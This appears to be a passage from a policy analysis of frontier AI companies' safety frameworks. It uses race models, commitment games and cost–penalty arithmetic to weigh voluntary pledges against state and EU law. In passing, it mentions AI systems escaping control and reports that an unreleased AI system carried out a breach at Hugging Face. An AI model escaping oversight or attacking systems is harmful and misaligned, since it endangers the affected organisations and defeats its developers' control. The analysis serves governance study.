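If one company turns users away, they can go to another, which may have its own safeguards, or to a downloadable model, whose use no company controls.

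Anterola and colleagues use an exposure factor to compare forms of access. Public access through a company's service counts as 1, and access for selected customers counts as less. Downloadable weights can count as more than 1, since people can copy the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards or build it into automated attack tools. Their values are illustrative priors, and they describe the evidence for how release conditions change harm as the weakest part of their cyber calculation.

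A restriction's effect depends largely on how long the company's lead lasts. Suppose a company limits a model to selected customers for a year, which cuts the model's exposure factor from 1 to 0.2. If no equivalent model appeared, this would avert 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 months' worth of the harm from public access. If an equally capable downloadable model appears after three months and everyone who wants to misuse the first model switches to it, the restriction averts only 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 months' worth, so leakage is 75 percent. If the downloadable model appears after nine months instead, leakage is 25 percent.

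The relevant lag is how long downloadable models take to match a leading company's model at a specific dangerous ability. A downloadable model might match the leading model at general office work long before it can find flaws in a hardened browser, or the other way around. A lag measured on an average of many benchmarks is therefore a weak guide to leakage in any one kind of harm. Restricting a model may also lengthen the lag, since other developers can't train their models on its answers if they can't use it.

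The release decisions of 2026 give a rough idea of the lag between leading companies. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities, and in October, OpenAI released the Critical-rated GPT-6.1 Terra to the public. The companies didn't use a common test, so the two models' abilities may differ, and Terra's safeguards limit what the public can do with it. Still, with a lag of about six months, a restriction wouldn't matter for long if the next company skipped the safeguards.

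Gan concludes that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if every lab published all its capability findings at once. None could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also speed up all the others, so each lab would take into account the full hazard it creates.

This result concerns research findings, not model weights, and the danger in Gan's model comes from AI systems that escape control, not from people who misuse them. Gan also points out that real publication comes late and leaves some research private, and that foreign rivals can read it. Publishing everything might weaken the race between labs while giving terrorists or foreign governments more research to misuse. Analysts should therefore use separate leakage rates for loss of control and misuse.

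### Delays, customers and the size of the prize

In 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed training its next model by about two months, although no common rule bound their rivals. Neither company could have accepted such a delay if even a small lead decided the outcome of the competition.

Gan's model is less extreme. At his value of κ, a lab that falls two months behind two evenly matched rivals has a 30 percent chance of winning the prize, down from 33 percent. A racing lab also loses very little overall by slowing down slightly, because it has already sped up to the point where the gain from arriving earlier barely exceeds the added danger. Delays of a few weeks or months therefore fit both the view that frameworks bind companies and the view that competition does. A year's delay would lower the chance to about 17 percent, so if a company waited that long while a rival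 sold an equally capable model, that would be much stronger evidence that its framework binds it.

Customers might also pay for safety. A bank may prefer a model that is less likely to leak its data or attack its servers, and a company with a record of incidents may lose government contracts. In Armstrong's model, this would restore part of the score that a team loses by being careful. If it restored half, the score would be c − 0.5s, and the two teams that chose s = 0.5 before would now choose complete safety.

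But customers pay to avoid harm to themselves. A bank has little reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger make a pathogen, so this incentive is probably weakest for the catastrophes that frameworks address. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs, so his results can't settle how much this incentive matters.

Anthropic found it could introduce its ASL-3 protections alone and at reasonable cost. This suggests that safety has been a fairly light burden so far or, in Armstrong's terms, that μ has been high. Anthropic expects this may not last, since the protections it once planned for more capable models are much harder to build.

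The results depend heavily on the assumed prize. When Gan keeps κ fixed and lowers the prize from 50 to 25 percent of the total value, racing labs put only 8.4 percent of their computing power into research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. When the prize is 75 percent of the total value, they put all the computing power not reserved for safety into research, and the probability rises to 81 percent. Nobody knows how large the prize will be. It could be very large if the first company to automate research keeps its lead, or modest if customers can easily switch to a later model.

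Companies may also misjudge how much they gain from racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits may be smaller than supporters of racing think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A company that believed this would hold back more than the models predict, even without a rule.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong's model by letting companies change the prize through a pledge to donate a share of any extremely large profits from AI. Losing is then less bad because part of the winner's profit goes to causes the losers also value, so companies have less reason to cut corners.

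Suppose two companies each pledge half the prize and regard the donations as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Under their formula, enmity then falls from 1 to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. With μ = 1 and capabilities known to everyone, the probability of disaster drops from 67 to 49 percent, and both companies' expected payoffs rise even after the donations.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company gives up profits alone. They also admit that a company rich enough to owe the donation might be powerful enough to avoid paying it.

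## The view that public commitments let rivals hold back together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but warned that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard.

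If the two executives meant what they said, the main thing keeping their companies from holding back is doubt that the others would do the same. None can see its rivals' plans or their unreleased models. A company could use a public framework to tell rivals at what point it will stop, and published test results could let them check. On this view, much of a framework's effect comes from changing what rivals do, so an analyst who looks only at the company that wrote it will miss part of the effect.

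### The dilemma zone

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers who each choose to play safe or unsafe in every round. Playing safe slightly reduces a developer's payoff and moves it one step forward. Playing unsafe doesn't reduce its payoff and moves it s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two share if they tie. A developer that plays unsafe throughout loses everything to a disaster with probability p.

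Suppose each developer always plays the same way, and leave out the small earnings along the way. If two safe developers earn 1 each per round, then

- two unsafe developers earn s(1 − p) each, because they finish sooner but may lose the prize;
- an unsafe developer racing a safe one earns 2s(1 − p), because it takes the whole prize, and the safe one earns nothing.

The pair does better by playing safe if 1 is greater than s(1 − p), or p is above 1 − 1/s. But that isn't enough for safety to spread. Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers who tend to copy more successful ones. Safety tends to win there only if it earns more on average than unsafe play against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires 1 + 0 to be greater than 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), or p to be above 1 − 1/(3s).

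With s = 1.5, the two boundaries are 1 − 1/1.5 ≈ 0.33 and 1 − 1/4.5 ≈ 0.78. In the dilemma zone between them, both developers would be better off playing safe, but unsafe play takes over. Above 0.78, safe play spreads without help.

The same payoffs show that the zone contains two different problems. At p = 0.5, an unsafe developer earns 1.5 against a safe rival, so it would race even if it were certain that the rival would be careful. At p = 0.7 it earns only 0.9, so it would rather be safe if the rival is. The preference changes at p = 1 − 1/(2s), or about 0.67. An announcement that the rival believes could be enough only above that point, where each developer wants to be safe if the other is, while below it a promise also needs a penalty for breaking it.

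These boundaries count only the developers' own gains and losses. By that standard, a 30 percent chance of disaster is worth taking, which is hard to accept if the disaster would be catastrophic for everyone. If a disaster also did outsiders harm equal to k times the prize, the lower boundary would fall to 0.33/(1 + k), or about 3 percent for k = 9. The developers' incentives wouldn't change, so they would still race, against the public interest, at any risk from about 3 to 78 percent.

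### Promises with a penalty

Han and colleagues then let the developers promise, before a race, to play safe. The promises take effect only if both developers make them. In the most important strategy, a developer keeps its promise if the rival has promised too, plays unsafe if the rival refuses, and punishes a rival that promises and then cheats.

At p = 0.5, two developers with this strategy each get a payoff of 1. When one of them meets a developer that openly refuses, both play unsafe and get 0.75 each. The refuser never gets to exploit a slow rival, so committing has a higher payoff than refusing once other developers also commit.

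The punishment reduces the advantage of cheats, who would otherwise earn 1.5. It works well when it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. If the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat, some cheats survive. An outside institution can impose the penalty instead, with similar results, though halving the penalty makes unsafe play more common in the dilemma zone.

When developers can make these promises, conditional commitment dominates in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and unconditional safety dominates at higher risk. At low risk, developers openly refuse to commit and race instead. Han and colleagues count this as an advantage over punishing all unsafe play, which also suppresses risks they consider worth taking. The advantage is doubtful for catastrophic risks because they harm outsiders.

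Companies' frameworks mostly lack these penalties and conditions. The Seoul commitments carry no penalty, and no company made its signature depend on a rival's conduct in the way the conditional strategy requires. Anthropic's conditional promise to match careful competitors comes closer, but nobody can use it to punish a competitor that only pretends to be careful. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's reputation could serve as the penalty.

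### Stopping when a rival stops

Developers in Han's game choose a strategy for the whole race, while Fudenberg and Koh let companies react during it. Their two companies develop at the same steady speed until each one decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. The hazard depends on how advanced the leader is and disappears once both have stopped. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's.

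They first assume that each company sees at once when the other stops. A company that continues gains extra profit growth from its own progress but risks losing everything to a catastrophe. For two companies that are level, the ceiling is the point at which the hazard rises to match that growth. If one company stops there, the other sees it, has no more reason to continue, and stops too. The first company can count on this, so neither goes past the ceiling. There is also a floor, the point at which a company would stop if its rival had never started.

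Perfect visibility prevents an endless race, but a ceiling of this kind can still be very dangerous because the companies weigh only their own profits. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard after t units of time is 0.2 × e^(0.4t), and when companies are level, progress makes each one's profits grow at a rate of 0.8. The hazard equals that rate at t ≈ 3.5, when the cumulative hazard is 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 78 percent. At the floor, t ≈ 1.9, the probability is already 44 percent.

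If companies learn late that a rival has stopped, the race can go on much longer. When one company stops first, its rival keeps pulling ahead and the danger continues until the news arrives. In a second example, the hazard is constant and a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. If news takes more than 15 units to arrive on average, there is an equilibrium in which both companies race until disaster, meaning that neither could gain by stopping alone. With a shorter delay, both always stop eventually, and once the delay is short enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to it.

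### How faster news can hurt

The calculation changes again if a company suspects that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but a company that didn't believe in the danger would behave the same way.

Suppose both companies have an understanding that they will stop today. Each can stop as planned or keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped. The table uses the paper's second example, with an 8 percent chance that the rival is the kind that stops. The values are multiples of the company's current profits per unit of time.

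| Choice | Rival stops | Rival never stops | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop today | 10 | 0.74 | 1.51 |
| Wait for confirmation, which takes 4 units on average | 4.1 | 1.18 | 1.42 |
| Wait for confirmation, which takes 1 unit on average | 6.9 | 1.18 | 1.65 |

When news that a rival has stopped travels slowly, waiting for it is dangerous because the company prolongs the hazard long afterward. The company therefore stops as planned. Faster news makes waiting less dangerous, so both companies wait and their understanding collapses.

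Even faster news helps again, because a company can now stop first and expect a reasonable rival to follow almost immediately. At this level of trust, the companies can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units on average. Between 2.3 and 0.56 units, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. Below 0.56, a company does better by stopping first than by racing forever.

For a given speed of news, Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three zones. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With medium trust, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria, and the model does not determine which one occurs. With high trust, two reasonable companies are unlikely to race forever. If news takes half a unit of time and the chance that the rival is reasonable is 50 percent, the probability that they race forever is below 1 percent. The medium zone disappears when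 news is fast enough.

The numbers are illustrative, and the required trust is so low only because racing in this example almost certainly ends in ruin. But the temptation to wait for proof is realistic. Anthropic's matching promise depends on strong evidence about its competitors. That is reasonable for one company, but if every company adopted the same clause, each might wait for evidence about the others. Han's promises avoid this because they take effect for both sides at once.

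### Pacing behind a safety threshold

Real companies can slow down and speed up again, and a dangerous AI model stays dangerous after its developer stops improving it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) include both facts in the second model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two companies each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g < 1. There is danger only when the more advanced company is above the threshold, and the hazard can increase with its distance from the threshold.

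Under the racing strategy, both companies always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, the company that is behind races, and the leader chooses when to slow down and let it catch up. If they are level at the threshold, both move at speed g and take no risk.

Which strategy is stable depends on how the hazard of racing compares with the profit growth a company gives up by pacing. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The hazard is an average over the whole race, weighted by how much the company values its profits at each time.

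- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the companies can't sustain pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra growth each company gets when both race. The upper cutoff is what a company gives up by slowing down alone.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, each company's expected profits are worth 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both would prefer to pace. But in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, then speeds up again when the rival draws level, gets 0.340, which is less than the 0.345 it would get by racing at once.

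A public commitment could matter most in this middle region, although the paper doesn't model announcements. Both outcomes are stable, so the companies need a way to move together from one to the other. In the lowest region, a framework without a penalty would probably change nothing, because a company does better by racing whatever its rival says it will do.

Faster safety progress also helps rivals hold back. If g rises to 0.9 and the hazard above the threshold is constant, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A hazard of 0.9 is far above both, so constant racing is unstable. But a safeguard that lowers the hazard without raising the threshold makes racing more attractive. If the leader is already far above the threshold, the companies may also keep racing because safety would take too long to catch up.

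### Hidden internal models

In the analysis so far, each company can see its rival's speed. In practice, a company may use a model internally for months before anyone outside knows what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay with a fixed lag between development and deployment. A company that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival can't undo by racing once it finds out.

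In the middle region, the companies can therefore sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. For the example above, with a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula limits the lag to about 0.61 units of time, a little over half the average time a race would last before disaster. With a lag of one unit, secretly racing is worth 0.410, more than the 0.400 from pacing. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the companies can sustain pacing whatever the lag.

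In this version of the policy model, an AI system creates danger only once the company deploys it. But an unreleased system carried out the Hugging Face breach, so the policy model leaves out part of the harm from hidden development.

As a remedy, Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, in companies to track their research. This seems to conflict with the results of Armstrong and colleagues, whose racing teams took more risk when they knew one another's capabilities. But Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can use the information only to judge how close the race is. Companies that can keep adjusting their speed can also use it to slow down when their rivals do. Reports on what a company is doing, such as whether it has paused a training run, are therefore more useful for joint restraint than benchmark scores that mainly show who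 is ahead.

The table suggests how an analyst could translate features of the frameworks into these models.

| Feature | Quantity in the models | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to stop at a stated threshold | Trust that the company will stop | Helps, but less if the company can easily revise the promise |
| System cards and Risk Reports | Speed of news about a rival | Helps a company that stops first, but may tempt others to wait |
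| Embedded evaluators | Lag before rivals learn about internal models | A shorter lag makes pacing easier |
| Published safety research | Speed g of the safety threshold | Lowers the hazard at which pacing becomes stable |
| Penalty for a broken promise | Speed that a cheat loses | Protects honest companies, but frameworks mostly lack one |

Reporting schedules give a rough estimate of how long rivals take to learn of a change. If a company reports every six months and its reports are the only source of news, the average delay is three months.

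### People and language models in the race game

All of these models depend on companies reacting to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people react to each other in a race. They paired participants in a game similar to Han's. Each round, safe play moved a player 1 step and unsafe play 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front won 100 points, or the two players split the points if they tied. A winner who had played unsafe could lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

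The game resembles the assurance problem in two of the three groups. In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always play safe get 59 points each. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player who always plays unsafe against an always-safe rival can expect about 49 points, so playing safe is the better reply. But against a rival who always plays unsafe, playing unsafe gives 27 points and playing safe only 5.

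Participants often played unsafe even at 90 percent. The experimenters had predicted that behavior would differ between the 60 and 90 percent groups and that people's general attitude to risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction. In an exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had just played unsafe. Players who were ahead tended to take less risk, though this was only borderline significant. The analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

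*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the human data with 60 sequences of play from each of seven language models in the same game. In the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 percent, but people's play was far more varied. Their games covered all eleven patterns the researchers identified, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

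A language model can also make plausible moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues found that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Telling a model to play a risk-seeking executive instead of a risk-averse one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An analyst who simulated AI companies with language models could therefore get almost any result by changing the prompt.

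The human results fit the idea that restraint and recklessness both spread between rivals. They are weak evidence of how strongly a company would respond, because a company has a board, investors and far more at stake, and because a setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk. The participants also couldn't make promises, so adding a round of public commitments, with and without a penalty for breaking them, would test this view more directly.

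### The attempts of 2026

In July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI. According to its title, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

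ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) reports that Amodei's essay set out three steps: companies would admit embedded evaluators, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

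Altman's reply is the clearest case so far of one company's public commitment prompting a rival to make a similar one. But it is weak evidence for joint restraint, because a company can let evaluators in without slowing down. In the models, evaluators matter because they make later promises about speed easier to check. Anthropic's later promise to wait 14 days before building on a new frontier model is a small example of such a promise.

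A stronger test would be whether rivals slow down when one company does. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's training delay don't show whether they do, because each company had its own security reasons. An analyst would need to see a company with no safety problem of its own change its schedule after a rival's announcement.

### The antitrust objection

Joint pacing has the same structure as a cartel. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's results, each company holds back as long as the other does, and both race forever after any breach. Economists use the same kind of strategy to explain how competitors keep prices high without a written contract. Fudenberg and Koh also note the criticism that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbent companies and their profits.

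Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to delay their products could easily violate it. A safety motive might not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument. AI companies that privately agreed on a release date would therefore take a serious legal risk, even if the delay made everyone safer.

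Supporters of pacing can reply that the law targets agreements, and that a company is free to slow down on its own and watch its rivals. The equilibria in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* don't require a contract. Companies could also agree to share test methods or admit the same evaluators, which would restrict competition much less than agreeing on how fast to develop.

This reply works best for the parts of coordination that are already easiest. In the middle region, the companies have to move from racing to holding back together, and the obvious way to do that is to discuss it with each other. Public statements aimed at rivals could also become evidence of an agreement. Peer punishment is even riskier, since companies that jointly cut off a cheater's access to chips or customers could face a claim that they organized a boycott.

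Higher profits from pacing wouldn't show whether the companies were acting in bad faith. In the example above, both companies gain because they avoid a disaster that would end their business. The paper leaves out customers, who would wait longer for better models. A government could weigh that delay and authorize a narrow form of cooperation, or it could set the pace itself.

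## The view that frameworks need legal force, and the case for leaving them voluntary

By December 2026, no government had set a pace for frontier AI development. California, New York and Illinois had taken the smaller step of passing laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. These laws make a company's promises binding but let the company decide most of what it promises.

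### Frameworks as drafts of law

Several AI companies described some of their earliest safety promises as temporary. According to Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, they meant to keep the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

California's lawmakers passed SB 53 because they found that some developers' reporting wasn't consistent or complete enough to protect the public, though they acknowledged that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's legislature adopted nearly the same finding.

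Anterola and colleagues add that outsiders often can't compare or audit the thresholds companies write. A company can therefore adopt a weaker threshold while claiming to be as committed as its rivals, who then feel pressure to do the same. They propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit now and an oversight body could enforce later.

Some critics want companies to pay for the harm they cause. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the public suffers the harm from developers' unsafe decisions (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

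OpenAI has proposed a middle option with mandatory testing. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reports that the company wants the federal government to evaluate the most capable models before release, but to leave the release decision to companies.

### What each instrument does to a framework

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. Its framework rules cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the risks of internal use. The law itself sets no capability thresholds. A company could apparently comply with a framework that never requires it to withhold a model, as long as the framework describes how the company reviews the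 risks before release.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That is a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's first policy. Only California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

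New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and copies most of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe their methods "in detail" and to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million the first time a company violates the act and $3 million each time after that. A new state office can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements.

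Illinois also requires an audit under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From January 1, 2028, large developers must have a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines the company's internal controls, and reports whether the company substantially complied. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the maximum penalties are the same as New York's. Because the audit measures compliance, a company can pass by following a weak framework.

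The European Union's AI Act relies less on the company's own text. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must test and secure the model, reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents, whatever it has promised in its framework. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they set in advance.

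The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of global annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and it can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The code also lists risks that companies must consider, including harmful manipulation, which probably explains the manipulation tier in OpenAI's governance framework.

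Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord of September 2026, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, it has four layers: controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, an internal team with the power to apply those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board that oversees the team and reviews the auditor's reports. It states no penalties, and President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord doesn't deal with the text of a framework, so an analyst could code it as a possible increase in detection and compliance, with no change in what the company has promised to do (and, in Gan's model, no slowing of the race).

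| Instrument | Effect on the framework | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, since January 2026 | Company must publish one and follow it | No required audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, with more detail | No required audit; a state office can add reporting rules | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315, main duties from January 2028 | Company must publish one and follow it | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
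| EU AI Act and code of practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Law requires risk reduction; signatories of the code also write a framework | AI Office | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None directly; adds controls and oversight | Auditor chosen by the company | None stated |

The American laws became weaker on their way to passage. An analysis for the California Legislature records that late amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California State Assembly describes an earlier draft that would have required annual audits from 2030, a requirement missing from the final law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its penalties from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million.

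### The case for flexible promises

The Cato Institute argues that rules written in advance tend to be too prescriptive for a technology that changes this fast. It praises the Accord for giving companies room to adapt and for letting them choose their own auditors without government licensing. Trump made a similar point when he told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex.

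The argument for leaving frameworks voluntary is stronger against laws that fix specific safeguards than against laws that let companies update them. As an invented example, suppose a law requires a fixed set of safeguards whose effectiveness falls by 3 percent a month as models and attackers change. After two years, they are about half as effective as at the start (0.97^24 ≈ 0.48). A voluntary rule that starts out half as protective as the law, but is updated to stay that effective, would be more protective than the law after about 23 months. California's law avoids this problem because companies can update their frameworks whenever they like, but for the same reason it guarantees much less.

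A company that publishes a promise also takes on some liability without a new law. Cato notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that breaks a public promise. Courts might also come to treat the Accord as the industry's standard of care, and an audit could help them tell an honest accident from negligence.

The FTC's powers are limited, however. For a first deceptive statement, it generally has to obtain an order against the company and can seek fines only if the company then breaks that order. Duball notes that Trump omitted the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. A company that made no promise, such as a new lab that never signed the Accord, could not be accused of breaking one.

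Voluntary rules can also give a government more discretion than a law would. Cato complains that the Accord doesn't specify who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or which sanctions the government may use. The sanctions could include market bans through export controls, which Cato says Anthropic has already faced over its Mythos and Fable models. The Accord's penalty is therefore unknown, and an analyst who sets it to zero is making an assumption.

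### The unsettled federal law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

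On July 23, the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let state laws that are more protective stay in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

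The industry wants one national rule. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December 1 panel where Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that differing state rules are especially costly for small firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, replied that a three-year freeze would leave states unable to respond to new risks: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Fiefia's own bill would have made large developers publish safety plans. It failed in Utah's Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (*White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026), and he plans to introduce it again.

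Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for making risk frameworks compulsory. But Trump opposes federal legislation, and any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Illinois's audits are therefore likely but not certain, since a federal law could override them before 2028.

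### When it pays to comply

A company that considers only its own interests will follow its framework if

C < (p × F) + R,

where C is the cost of complying, p is the probability that the authorities catch and penalize a violation, F is the penalty, and R is the expected loss from a damaged reputation.

Suppose a hypothetical company with yearly revenue of $50 billion has to delay a model that would bring in 5 percent of that revenue, or $2.5 billion a year. Each month of delay then costs the company about $208 million. This example assumes that p is 30 percent and leaves R out for now.

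Under SB 53, the expected penalty for one violation is at most 0.3 × $1 million = $300,000. The company would lose that much revenue in a little over an hour of delay. It would gain by releasing the model even if it were certain to be caught. The law doesn't define how to count violations, but the expected penalty would match the cost of delay only if the breach counted as nearly 700 violations.

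Adding the other states changes little. A repeat offender that paid the maximum in California, New York and Illinois would owe $7 million, which makes the expected penalty $2.1 million. Even with the higher maximums that California and New York dropped, $10 million and $30 million, the combined expected penalty would be only $12 million.

A fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.5 billion, and the expected penalty would be $450 million. That is more than twice the cost of a month's delay, so the company would comply, as it would at any detection probability above about 14 percent (208 / 1,500). It would not comply with a three-month delay, which would cost $625 million. Three percent is also the maximum fine. If the regulator usually imposed a tenth of that, the expected penalty would be $45 million, and the company would not wait even one month.

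The example overstates C if customers keep paying for an older model while they wait, or if the new one is expensive to run. Even a quarter of that cost, $52 million, would be far above the state penalties.

Reputation could matter much more than these penalties. The company would wait a month under SB 53 if it expected a breach to reduce its revenue by 0.5 percent, or $250 million. The state laws probably work mostly through reputation. SB 53 protects employees who report violations and bans misleading statements about compliance, and Illinois's audits will produce a public report. If an audit raised p to 90 percent, the expected fine for a first violation would still be only $900,000, but customers and investors would be much more likely to learn of the breach.

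### The incentive to write a weaker text

California, New York and Illinois can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, but none of them sets a minimum for how strict the framework must be. A company that expects to break a promise can therefore remove it first. Under California's SB 53, the company may be able to release the model before publishing that change, because it has 30 days to publish it.

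Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law didn't prevent the change, but the timing isn't evidence that the law caused it, since Anthropic didn't list legal liability among its three reasons.

Companies that mean to keep their promises can have the same incentive, because they might break an exact rule by accident, as Anthropic did with its late round of tests. With a large fine at stake, a company's lawyers would probably advise it to promise tests "at appropriate intervals" instead.

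The fine's effect on safety depends on what companies would have done without it. Suppose two hypothetical companies each have the revenue and the new model from the example above. Each can write a strict framework that requires a two-month delay, costing $417 million, or a weak one that requires a half-month delay, costing $104 million.

Company A gains $200 million in trust from the strict text and would lose $150 million in reputation by breaking either text. For Company B, whose customers care more, the gain is $350 million and the loss would be $450 million. A company that tries to follow the strict text still has a one-in-five chance of breaking it. Each company chooses the combination of text and behavior that is best for it.

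| Rule | Company A | Company B | Combined delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | Strict text, breaks it | Strict text, follows it | 2 months |
| SB 53's maximum | Strict text, breaks it | Strict text, follows it | 2 months |
| 3 percent of turnover | Weak text, follows it | Weak text, follows it | 1 month |
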